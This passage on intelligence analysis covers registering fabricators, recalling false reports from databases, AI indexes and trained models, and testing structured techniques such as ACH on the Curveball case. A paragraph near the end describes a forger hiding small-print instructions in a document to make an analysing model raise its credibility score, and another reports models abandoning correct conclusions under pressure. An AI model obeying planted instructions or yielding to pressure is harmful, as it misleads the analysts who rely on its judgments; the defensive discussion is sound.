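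This was a clever way to compare sources without revealing their names. It would have produced a few false matches. Among 500 people born in Budapest over 30 years, for example, about 11 pairs would share a date of birth by chance. Missed matches were a greater danger, because a fabricator who gave each buyer a different date of birth would never match his own earlier card. It is now easier to fake papers that support a new date of birth, at least for someone who sends only images. A modern register would do better to compare fingerprints or faces when officers meet the source. For a source who exists only online, it could compare payment accounts and reused wording or pictures.

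At a meeting on 15 January 1957, representatives of the FBI, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Staff indicated that they did not expect to take an active part in the plan. This was a limited setback, since the plan had named only the CIA, the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force as participants. But the head of Air Force intelligence questioned how far the rules should dictate what an agency did after a match.

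The revised plan gave the agencies more freedom. The January draft had required each agency to avoid further dealings with a fabricator and to report anyone it suspected. Under the April version, an agency could decide whether to keep using a fabricator, and had to report one only after substantiating its suspicion. The Intelligence Advisory Committee approved this version on 14 May, according to its *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room, Administration Building Central Intelligence* (1957).

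Neither of the 1957 versions required a list of the fabricator's past reports, so the register could help stop an agency from hiring a known fabricator but did nothing about the reports he had already sold. The agencies had some reason to be reluctant, since few documents would be more useful to a hostile spy than a central record of everyone's sources and their reports. Defense HUMINT made the same omission 45 years later, when it issued a notice about a man but left his report in circulation.

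The idea of a register survives in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive Number 304* (2008, amended in 2009), which includes "an interagency source registry" among the services that the CIA's director arranges for all the agencies. The directive also makes the director responsible for a shared vocabulary to describe sources, which is useful because readers of the 2002 estimate could learn little from words like "defector".

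### US citation rules

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite the reports behind a finished paper in endnotes and to describe what affects each source's quality, such as access and motive. The first version dates from 2007, two years after the commission complained that nobody could trace papers back to their sources.

A separate standard, 206-01, sets out how to cite public information, data bought from companies, and open-source intelligence. The current version covers AI-generated material. It is dated 2 December 2024, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). ODNI still lists both the directive and the standard.

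These rules provide most of what an agency needs to recall a written assessment, but they work less well for speeches and conversations. Powell's audience heard his claims without endnotes, and a minister who remembers a claim from a briefing may repeat it for years. An agency can partly address this by recording who attended each briefing and which reports the briefer used.

AI-generated material is also harder to cite than a report. If an analyst cites a chatbot's answer, readers can see that it came from a chatbot, but a recall depends on knowing which reports the chatbot used.

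### Reports in a search index

Suppose analysts in 2002 had used an AI assistant of a kind now common. Its software splits every report into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer.

In July an analyst asks what is known about mobile weapons plants in Iraq. The AI assistant retrieves passages from the asylum seeker, the Iraqi National Congress source and Curveball, and writes that several sources have described such plants. The fabrication notice is in the same database, but it is about a man's honesty, and the search may not find it if it doesn't mention mobile plants. The assistant would then repeat the human analysts' mistake, faster and for everyone who asked.

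This is the easiest case to fix. If every passage carries its report's serial number, the agency can block all the passages from a report as soon as it recalls that report. It should also block translations of those passages and other agencies' reports that quote them, which may have different serial numbers.

The software should keep the passages out of the model's answers without deleting them, and show the recall notice to anyone whose question would have retrieved them. If it deleted them completely, an analyst who half remembered the claim would search for it and find neither the claim nor the reason for its withdrawal. If the fabricator then sold the same story to another service, it would look new.

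### Summaries of summaries

Blocking the original report does not change the summaries that a model has already written from it. Suppose a summary of 40 reports includes the claim that "several sources" described mobile plants, and one of those sources was a fabricator. When the agency recalls his report, it has to check whether "several" is still true without him. It cannot just delete his part of the summary, because the claim also rests on other reports.

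Summaries also return to the database, where the assistant can retrieve them for later answers. An answer in September may rely on an August summary that relied on the false report from July. If the September answer cites only the August summary, an analyst may count that summary as a new source. This is circular reporting within one agency, and it can happen without anyone copying by hand.

Asking the model to cite its sources helps trace the answers affected by a false report, but it isn't enough, because the model can use a report without citing it or cite one that doesn't support the sentence. In an invented example, a false report is among the passages given to the model for 200 answers, and the model cites it in 120. A recall based on citations would miss the other 80 answers, some of which the report may have influenced.

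An agency can avoid this by recording everything the model received for each answer, along with the question, the time and the version of the model. A recall then finds all 200 answers. The software can generate each one again without the false report, and an analyst can compare the two versions. Some differences will be due to chance, since a model often words the same answer differently each time, so she should look for changed judgments rather than changed wording. The recall will also include answers that the report did not affect. Checking these wastes some of her time, but she can start with the answers that reached policymakers.

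### Models trained on reports

A false report is hardest to recall when an agency has trained a model on it. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that determine a model's output, and each report changes many of them slightly, so the finished model contains no passage that someone could delete. The model may also repeat a fabricator's claim without any sign of its source.

Training the model again without the false report removes the report's influence for certain, but this can be very expensive for a large model. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, called machine unlearning. Some of these train the model further so that it stops producing the unwanted information. Their success is difficult to verify, because a model that no longer repeats a claim when asked directly may still repeat it when asked in a different way. It may also keep a conclusion drawn from the claim, for example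 that Iraq was good at hiding factories in vehicles.

The agency can also prepare for recalls by dividing its reports into, say, 20 groups, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. If it recalls a report, it has to retrain only the model trained on the group containing that report. Each model is trained on less material, so the answers may be worse.

It seems wiser not to train models on reports from human sources. An agency can use other material to teach a model the vocabulary and format of its work, and keep the reports in a searchable index where it can block them. The model would be somewhat less fluent on the subject, but the agency could withdraw a source's claims on the day it discovers he is lying.

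The table below, inferred from the cases and systems described above, shows what a recall would involve in each place a false report can reach.

| Where the false report is | What a recall has to do | Record needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Report database | Attach the notice and block normal use | A code linking all reports from the same source |
| Finished paper | Reassess the judgment and tell the readers | Citations with serial numbers; a list of recipients |
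| Briefing or speech | Tell the people who heard it | Reports used; a list of those present |
| AI search index | Block the passages and show the notice | Serial number on every passage and copy |
| AI summary | Generate it again and compare | Everything the model received; its version |
| Trained model | Retrain it or stop using it | A list of every report used in training |

### AI as a tool for recall

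AI could also find copies of a false claim that have no citation. A search by meaning can match the statement that Iraq decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories with a differently worded sentence in a draft speech. Such a search of Powell's draft would probably have flagged the passage that the division chief failed to recognise. It would also have flagged sentences based on Curveball, who told a similar story, so a person would still have had to work out which source each sentence used, a task that takes an afternoon for a single important speech.

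This method works best for fabricated details that nobody else reported, such as an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998. It would be less effective against a common claim, because thousands of unrelated papers might contain it.

Recalls also help an agency judge its sources in future. Mulligan argues that AI makes it more important to build and test a source's reliability over time. An agency can do this only if it records which of a source's reports later proved false. Otherwise, a source can seem reliable because nobody has checked its many false reports.

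### Secrecy and false recalls

The log that makes a recall possible connects every report from one source, so a spy who got into it could read the reports together and perhaps identify the source. The planners of 1953 tried to prevent this by giving only four people access to the register. A computer system can limit access in a similar way by storing the code that links a source's reports separately and showing each analyst only that a particular report is no longer valid.

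An enemy who could issue recalls would be even more dangerous than one who could read them, because he could make an agency discard its best agent's reports just before an attack. A recall should therefore need approval from two people in different offices, and the agency should sign it digitally, as it might sign an image. Recalls should also be reversible, because some will be wrong even when no enemy has interfered, and this is another reason to block reports instead of erasing them.

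An agency could test how well it recalls false reports by planting one. It would put an invented report into the database, let it circulate for a month among analysts whose managers knew about the test, and then withdraw it. A week later, it would search every paper, briefing and AI-written answer for the invented claim and count how many still contained it. The report would have to be about something trivial, and the managers would have to keep it from reaching policymakers.

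## Structured analytic techniques

An agency can recall a report only after someone discovers it is false. Until then, analysts have to make judgments from a mixture of true and false reports. They can reason badly even from good evidence, as the CIA's analysts did when they explained away the wall that contradicted Curveball's story. A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure meant to expose the assumptions and alternatives in an analyst's reasoning so that colleagues can find and challenge weak steps.

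Such techniques existed before the Iraq estimate. Between 1978 and 1986, Richards Heuer of the CIA wrote articles about how analysts think, and the agency published a collection of them as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). But analysts were largely free to ignore the techniques. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts that a US law made them compulsory in 2004, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq. In May 2004, the month in which it recalled Curveball's reports, the CIA required its analysts to attend half-day sessions on tradecraft. The CIA's *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), a booklet based on those sessions, recommends testing assumptions rigorously and clearly understanding the weaknesses in the reporting.

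### Checking assumptions

The simplest technique is the key assumptions check. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government handbook of 12 techniques from 2009, divides it into four steps:

1. Analysts review their current judgment.
2. They write down every premise it depends on, including those nobody has stated.
3. They challenge each premise.
4. They keep only the premises that must be true for the judgment to hold.

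A list of the premises behind the 2002 judgment on mobile germ-weapon plants would have included the claim that Curveball had worked on the programme. Someone would then have had to write down how the agencies knew this. No American had confirmed it, and a blank space beside that premise would have been hard to miss.

Another premise was that Iraq still had weapons to hide. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) describes a later CIA assessment whose drafters identified four key assumptions. For each, they weighed the evidence, noted gaps and considered what would follow if it was wrong. They also looked for signs that an assumption had once been true but no longer was. That last check fits Iraq well, because Iraq had undeclared weapons in early 1991 and then destroyed them.

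The technique is less useful when everyone shares an assumption. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, writes in the foreword to Heuer's book that forecasts with plausible premises and almost unanimous support have turned out "dead wrong". Experts using the technique in 2002 might have listed the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, questioned it only mildly and kept it.

A question can also contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question, because it assumes that weapons of mass destruction exist. An analyst who receives a leaked recording of a general can make the same mistake by asking what the general meant before asking whether he said those words.

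### Heuer's matrix

Heuer's best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts score each item of evidence against several hypotheses and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. It has eight steps, which Mandel and colleagues set out as follows:

1. List all the possible hypotheses. Only one of them should be able to be true, and together they should cover every possibility.
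2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the evidence against each hypothesis and draw a tentative conclusion.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
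7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify future observations that would support or undermine them.

The ratings usually run from +2, for highly consistent, to −2, for highly inconsistent, but only the negative ones count towards the score. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher even though almost none of the evidence supports it.

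This rule is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. Mandel and colleagues suspect it comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a general claim but never prove it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a single item of evidence can rarely refute a claim about one country's weapons, and supporting evidence can make such a claim more probable. Because ACH ignores support, it discards part of the likelihood ratio.

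### Mobile weapons plants in a matrix

The table below applies ACH to evidence that US agencies held by the autumn of 2002, as the Silberman-Robb Commission later described it. The ratings are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones. The four hypotheses combine answers to two questions, whether Iraq had mobile germ-weapon plants and whether Curveball was telling the truth as he knew it. The "two other people" exclude the source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared a fabricator.

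| Evidence | A: plants exist, Curveball truthful | B: no plants, Curveball honestly mistaken | C: no plants, Curveball inventing | D: plants exist, Curveball inventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball described working on the plants in technical detail | +2 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Two other people each reported mobile plants | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents about "mobile fermentation" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
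| Inspectors had searched for years without finding a plant | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Satellite images of another reported site showed no plant | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| A wall blocked the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly took | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two foreign services had voiced doubts about Curveball | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Score with only A and B** | **−2** | **−3** | | |
| **Score with all four** | **−5** | **−6** | **−1** | **−2** |

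Suppose nobody considers that Curveball invented his story, so the matrix has only columns A and B. Both hypotheses assume he is honest, so the wall and the foreign services' doubts count equally against each. Neither item helps to tell A from B, so an analyst who follows step 4 removes both, along with the Iraqi documents. Hypothesis A then wins by −2 to −3. The analyst has followed the instructions correctly but has discarded the best evidence against Curveball and concluded that the plants exist.

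With columns C and D added, the wall and the doubts now separate the hypotheses, so the analyst keeps that evidence. Both hypotheses in which Curveball is inventing now score far better than the two in which he is honest. But C and D are only one point apart, and that gap depends on debatable ratings. If the analyst decided that a well-hidden plant could easily escape inspectors and satellites, and changed those two ratings to 0, D would score 0 and move ahead of C.

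The matrix therefore gives good reason to distrust Curveball but barely helps to decide whether Iraq had mobile plants, which would have been a fair summary of what the agencies knew in 2002.

Even an analyst who never thought of columns C and D could have seen in step 6 that the conclusion depended on one man. If she had removed Curveball's account from the two-column version, B's score would have improved to −1 and overtaken A's.

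### False evidence in the matrix

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts rate how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, assuming the item is true. None of the method's eight steps requires them to score whether the item is true, so false evidence counts as true unless someone adds that score.

An analyst can account for credibility by multiplying each rating by a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose she gives Curveball's account and the two other people's reports a weight of 0.5, because nobody has confirmed that these sources had access to what they described. She leaves the failed searches and the satellite images at 1. In the two-column version, B improves from −3 to −1.5 while A stays at −2, so she concludes that there are probably no plants. She still wrongly believes that Curveball is honest, but his account has less influence on her conclusion.

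These weights are a rough substitute for Bayes' rule, and they are easy to abuse. An analyst who sees the scores first can adjust the weights until her preferred hypothesis wins. It would be better for colleagues who validate sources or examine documents to set the weights before anyone fills in the matrix.

ACH also treats every row as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a forger sends the CIA a memo in which an Iraqi official describes moving a germ plant by road. The analyst believes the memo and rates it −2 for both hypotheses without plants. C falls from −1 to −3, and D takes the lead at −2. Two more memos from the same forger lower C to −7. Since only negative ratings count, the forger has to contradict the rivals of his preferred hypothesis, and a language model can write as many contradictions as he wants. Analysts can limit the damage by giving each origin one row, however many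 documents come from it.

Analysts may not think of deception until they have some sign of it, and a good deceiver gives none. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* therefore recommends that analysts keep a deception hypothesis under consideration even without immediate evidence for it, and reject it only with good cause.

But a deception hypothesis can be too flexible. Almost any evidence is consistent with a clever enemy having arranged everything, so that hypothesis's column would collect few negative ratings and might always rank first. The CIA's analysts reasoned this way when they supposed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. A useful deception hypothesis has to specify the deceiver and his motive, and it has to be possible to disprove. If Curveball had invented his story to gain asylum, his supposed colleagues should not know him and his travel records should contradict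 him. If they remembered him from the project, that would count against the hypothesis.

### Checklists for deception

A set of checklists covering four subjects helps analysts decide how seriously to take the possibility of deception. IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* credits the checklists to a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson. The CIA's handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer*, has no separate technique for deception but includes detecting it in its check on the quality of information.

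An analyst begins with the possible deceiver's motive, opportunity and means. Curveball had all three: he wanted asylum, no American could question him, and he knew enough chemical engineering to describe a working plant. An honest engineer in the same position would also have had all three, so they should have led to more checks rather than a conclusion about whether he was lying.

The checklist on past practice covers how an adversary has deceived others before. It could have misled analysts in 2002, when Iraq's record of hiding weapons made them trust the source Curveball more. They paid too little attention to exiles' record of selling invented intelligence, which US agencies had known about since the early Cold War. Analysts should therefore fill in this checklist for each person or group who could have deceived them, including the source.

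Analysts next consider how vulnerable the sources are, meaning how easily someone could control them or feed them false information. An agency's own satellite is fairly safe, although an adversary can put a decoy under it. A public Telegram channel is very vulnerable, because anyone can send it a video. Curveball's reports were vulnerable mainly because the Americans depended on another service to question him.

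The last checklist is for evaluating the evidence itself. Analysts look for contradictions within an account and compare it with other kinds of evidence. They should have given the wall heavy weight here. Of the checklists, this one is the easiest to apply to a file from an unknown sender, whose motive and history an agency cannot investigate.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2008 handbook recommends considering deception while checking the source, the information and its relevance, and warns against leaving it to a separate review. It also recommends recording the results so that analysts do not forget earlier concerns, and judging the information separately from the source. One of its questions is what changes anyone has made to the data since collection. In 2008 such a change might have been a translator's summary, but the question applies equally well to a recording edited with AI.

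### Fifty analysts and a truth serum

The best-documented trial of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports what the analysts wrote while working. A second paper on the same trial, by Mandel and colleagues, reports the probabilities the analysts gave afterwards.

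The researchers randomly chose 25 of the analysts to attend a half-day course in ACH and use it on a problem. The other 25 worked on the problem however they liked and took the course later. All 50 had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20 percent, the Conda 30 percent and the Dengo 45 percent. They also had 12 facts about the man, such as his age and languages, and knew how common each was in each tribe.

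If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 percent chance that he is Conda, 31 percent that he is Dengo, 15 percent that he is Bango and 8 percent that he is Acanda. On the 12 facts alone, he fits the Acanda slightly better than the Conda, but he is less likely to be Acanda because only one person in 20 is. ACH has no step for base rates such as the tribes' sizes, and few of the analysts who used it took them into account.

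| Result | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Match between ratings of each fact's usefulness and its real usefulness (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 |
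| Conclusion agreed with the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Neither group did much better than guessing, which would pick the right tribe a quarter of the time. Assigning probabilities at random would have given an average error of 33 points. The difference in error between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not show that ACH makes analysts less accurate, but it gives no sign that ACH makes them more accurate. ACH did help analysts recognise useful evidence, although the people in the ACH group who recognised it best were hardly more accurate than the rest of that group.

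Many also departed from the method. Only 5 of the 25 followed their training and relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues consider this sensible because it keeps more of the information. British Defence Intelligence has made a similar change in its manual. Its analysts score how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, then add up all the scores.

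Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the average error fell by 35 percent. When they then averaged the answers of all 50 analysts, the total reduction was 61 percent. Averaging mostly cancels errors that differ between analysts. It would have helped little against Curveball's lies, because the analysts who believed him would have made the same error.

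The researchers told the analysts that the prisoner had taken a truth serum so that nobody would worry about deception, but deception is the difficulty that matters most for forged evidence. They also gave the analysts all four hypotheses, so the trial could not measure whether ACH makes somebody add a missing one, which is where its value would have come from in the Curveball case. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are murkier, so they see no reason why ACH would work better on them. Their reply is persuasive for scoring evidence but less so for thinking of hypotheses.

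### Other trials

Researchers have tested ACH in at least six experiments, which together suggest little or no overall benefit and possibly some harm. Most of the experiments were small. In one with 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues summarise, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The reduction appeared only among people with no experience as analysts, partly because the experienced analysts were less biased to begin with. Another experiment had nine groups of three students, but every group used a version of ACH, so there was no comparison group without it. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments, published in 2000, that tested structured hypothesis testing with military analysts. It made the analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in the other.

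Some newer methods are less rigid. An online experiment compared unaided reasoning, a technique with a fixed order of steps, and TRACE, a web application that lets people work more flexibly. The TRACE users produced the best reasoning. However, the fixed-order technique did not use ACH's matrix, and the participants were online workers with university degrees rather than intelligence analysts. The result favours flexible support, but it doesn't show that TRACE would beat ACH in an agency.

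*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation, is more favourable. It reviewed a random sample of research and found moderate to strong support for ACH and two other techniques. It also found that weighting evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. If that is right, the most distinctive rule of ACH is not its most useful part. Mandel and colleagues think the research is too weak to justify a favourable verdict, and they call a similar conclusion in a 2017 review "unwarranted".

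In the dissertation's survey of 80 analysts at a US intelligence agency, a third said they never used structured techniques. The survey found no significant relationship between time pressure and use, although analysts often complain that the techniques take too long. Analysts who had training in the techniques, or thought them valuable, were more likely to use them.

In a pilot study for RAND, Artner and colleagues looked for the techniques in finished intelligence papers. The techniques appeared in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, and 8 of 20 papers from a mixed sample of CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency work. The papers that used them considered a wider range of possible outcomes. The researchers did not measure whether those papers were more accurate, and analysts may have used some techniques without mentioning them.

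All the papers that used structured techniques dealt mainly with what RAND calls "mysteries", such as how a country's politics might develop. None used them on a "puzzle", a question that enough evidence could settle. Whether Iraq had mobile weapons plants was a puzzle, as is whether a recording is genuine. Few of the 63 papers consistently described how reliable their sources were, so most would have given little help to a reader who suspected a false report.

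None of these results shows how well the techniques cope with planted evidence. The British trial used the truth serum to rule out such evidence. The earlier experiments that Dhami and colleagues describe presented evidence in stages, so that it first favoured one hypothesis and later became balanced or favoured another. Those experiments tested whether people change their minds, without testing whether they recognise false evidence.

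A suitable trial would give analysts realistic case files and plant a forged document in half of them. Some analysts would use ordinary ACH, some would add a deception column and credibility weights, and some would work unaided. The researchers would measure how far the forgery changed each group's judgment. They would also need to count how often each group rejected genuine documents, because a group could resist forgeries simply by distrusting every document.

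### The defence of the techniques

Supporters reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer argued in 2009 that researchers should judge ACH by the quality of the analysis, because an accurate probability is hard to define for a single event. Artner and colleagues report that supporters value the techniques for encouraging collaboration and making an analyst's logic visible. This argument is strongest for scenario exercises. When experiments showed that scenarios made forecasts less accurate, Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson answered that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one.

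ACH is harder to defend in this way, because analysts who use it end up ranking hypotheses by likelihood. Mandel and colleagues also point out that the US handbook calls ACH "highly effective" without citing evidence. A technique that agencies promote as highly effective should improve analysts' answers.

Even if ACH does not produce the right answer, its audit trail could be valuable when evidence turns out to be false. If the CIA's analysts had kept a matrix in 2001, the wall would have had its own row, and an analyst at another agency could have seen the rating and asked why it was not lower. After the CIA recalled Curveball's reports in 2004, someone could have removed his row and seen which judgments changed.

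The British trial shows that the record can be unreliable. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, and 24 did not apply their scoring rule consistently. A reader who saw only the matrix would have misunderstood what many of them believed. But a manager who compared the matrix with the conclusion could have noticed the mismatch and asked about it.

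### Language models as analysts

Language models can now carry out these techniques, which improves some models' results and worsens others'. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from fields such as medicine, finance and accident investigation. They removed the conclusions from finished reports and had each model propose hypotheses worth investigating. The models answered directly in one version of the test, and in the other they could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, and apply several in sequence.

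Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings agreed closely with those of human experts. Each model received a rating based on how often its answers won. With the structured techniques, one model's rating rose by 88 points and another's fell by almost 60. If these ratings work like those in chess, the first model's answers with the techniques would beat its answers without them in about 62 percent of comparisons, and the second model's would do so in about 41 percent. How well a model performed without the techniques was almost unrelated to how much they helped. Zhong and colleagues saw some models narrow their candidate hypotheses too far, which is a serious fault when the missing hypothesis may be that the source is lying.

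Newer models have since surpassed the strongest ones in this test, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the size and direction of the effects may have changed. An agency should test each new model with and without the techniques instead of assuming that a procedure written for people will help. The researchers tried to keep the facts in the cases faithful to the original reports, so the test measured how well models form hypotheses from honest evidence. A model could do very well on it and still fail to recognise a forgery.

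*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it when pressed towards a particular answer. An analyst whose superiors expect to find weapons might put that expectation into her question without noticing. If the model agrees, she may mistake its answer for independent support. She can reduce this risk by asking the question in several ways, including one that presumes there are no weapons, and comparing the answers.

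Other developers use models to organise an argument and leave the decision to the analyst. In one demonstration of *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes two competing judgments about the next five years and compares both with a collection of documents. The software extracts claims and evidence from the documents and shows how they relate. Its developers tested it through demonstrations and expert feedback, which can show whether people find it useful but not whether they reach better conclusions. A tool like this could make an audit trail much easier to keep, but a forged document in the collection would appear in the argument alongside the genuine ones.

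Models may be most useful for the sensitivity check in step 6, which people often skip. In the British trial, 10 of the 25 analysts using ACH did not do it. Suppose an analyst has 200 reports that go back to 12 origins. She could have a model fill in the matrix once with all the reports and then 12 more times, leaving out one origin each time. If the conclusion changes only when one origin is left out, officers know which to investigate first. Someone has to trace the origins correctly beforehand, but the model doesn't have to recognise a lie.

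The analyst should still check the ratings that decide the result, because a model can misread a document or accept a false one as readily as a person can. A forger could also hide an instruction in a document, in text too small for a person to notice, telling the model to give the document a high credibility score. An agency can reduce this risk by having the software treat everything in a document as evidence, never as an instruction, though current models don't always keep the two apart. The agency should also take credibility weights from the officers who validated the source, so that text in a forged document can't raise the document's score.

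## Red cells, devil's advocates and internal dissent

Officers who doubt a source can lower his credibility score only if their colleagues accept the doubt. In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued that the agency should not rely on Curveball, and she lost. Agencies have tried several ways to give such challenges more force. US law uses the phrase "red team analysis" for alternative analysis in general, but the people in this table do different jobs:

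| Who | What they do | What they might have done about Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Red cell | Imagine how the adversary thinks | Explain why Saddam might bluff about weapons he no longer had |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Argues against a judgment because a manager asked for it | Write the case that Curveball had invented the mobile plants |
| Forgery testers | Plant fakes and count how many their colleagues catch | Send in an invented defector in 2001 and see who believed him |
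| Sincere dissenter | Disagrees because she thinks the judgment is wrong | Object to the use of Curveball's reports |

The CIA had a sincere dissenter in 2002, so the Curveball case shows how far one could get.

### The dispute over Curveball

By mid-December 2002 the CIA expected the president or another senior official to give a speech on Iraq's weapons. An executive assistant to John McLaughlin, the deputy director of central intelligence, called a meeting for 19 December to settle how far the agency trusted Curveball. *Case Study* describes the argument there between two women, a biological weapons analyst from the CIA's weapons centre and the operations officer ("group chief") responsible for the country whose service handled Curveball.

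The group chief said that nobody had vetted Curveball adequately. She recalls repeating the warning that a German representative had given her division chief over lunch. She pointed out that Curveball's reports had improved markedly over time, then declined after his resettlement. The analyst answered that the reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and questioned whether the group chief knew the reporting well enough to judge it.

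The executive assistant looked to the analyst for answers because he considered her the "master" of the case. She probably knew Curveball's reports better than anyone else in the room, but the group chief's objection was about Curveball himself, and she could not answer it from his reports. The assistant also understood that without Curveball, the judgment on biological weapons would rest on one other human source and little else.

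The group chief says she and her division chief then took their concerns to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, who told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should do it. Pavitt did not recall the meeting, but he agreed that the decision belonged to the analysts. Defense HUMINT had taken the same position, so the analysts had the final say on Curveball, whom they had never questioned.

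In late January 2003 the CIA asked the Germans for transcripts of Curveball's interviews. The CIA's station in Germany replied that the German service had been unable to verify his reports. The station called the source "problematical" and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using him on such an important subject. The division then emailed the executive assistant that the Germans feared Curveball had lacked direct access, but would allow public use of his claims and would not refute them. In a memo on 3 February, the assistant asked the division chief where Curveball was and how people in Germany might react after the speech. The memo concentrated on the risk that Curveball would embarrass the United States in public.

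*Case Study* concludes that the criticism became milder in writing and as it rose through the agency. The surviving wording supports this:

| When | Who told whom | Description of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2002, over lunch | German representative to the division chief | Curveball might be "a fabricator" |
| December, by email | Group chief to other operations officers | He may have been "embellishing, a bit" |
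| 20 December, in a memo | Executive assistant to the weapons analyst | "Legitimate questions" remained |
| Late January, by email | Division to the executive assistant | The Germans "cannot vouch for" the information |

None of the written versions is false, but a busy reader could take them as routine caution. The December memo, which the assistant meant to use to brief McLaughlin, also opened by saying that the agencies had found Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review".

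### Conflicting memories

The division chief says he crossed out the Curveball material in a draft of Powell's speech and then told McLaughlin that Curveball could be a fabricator. He remembers McLaughlin replying, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin does not remember any such meeting, and his official calendar does not show one. McLaughlin said it was inconceivable that he would have let Powell use the material after such a warning.

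The group chief and Pavitt partly support the division chief. Both remember him telling them about the conversation around that time. But they heard about it from him, so their memories are direct evidence that he told the story early and only indirect evidence that the conversation took place. Another operations officer recalls that the division chief complained about the draft and said the Germans considered Curveball a "flake". This officer emailed the concerns to a different aide of McLaughlin's. The executive assistant remembers neither the email nor any such concerns.

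McLaughlin does remember his assistant mentioning in passing some issue with Curveball. He also recalls asking the weapons analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances, but the analyst's own judgment was in dispute.

George Tenet, the director, called the division chief the night before the speech to get a number for another foreign service. The division chief says the call came at about midnight and that he warned Tenet about problems with the German reporting. He says Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet says he called in the early evening, that they did not discuss Curveball, and that he heard of no concerns until well after the main fighting had ended.

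The commission took no testimony under oath and did not decide who was right. It was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but less sure that anyone had given him the details.

McLaughlin later argued that the lunchtime warning should have led at once to a formal notice and the withdrawal of some reports. He added that nobody objected when the agencies used Curveball in the October estimate or showed him pictures of the captured trailers. This is fair criticism of the operations officers, who could have forced a decision by writing "possible fabricator" in a notice. But McLaughlin's office also received written warnings before the speech, and its staff could have acted on them without a formal notice.

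### Assigned and sincere disagreement

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether people respond differently to assigned and sincere dissent, which bears on whether an official devil's advocate would have done better than the group chief. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments presented as coming from other group members, which the experimenters had written beforehand. The participant learned that two of the others also preferred a low award. In some groups another member, person B, argued for a high one.

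Some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking came from B's apparent sincerity. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The assigned advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for their original view.

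Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions that people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real view was unknown. The sincere dissenter stimulated better results than all three, including the advocate who believed the position he was assigned to argue.

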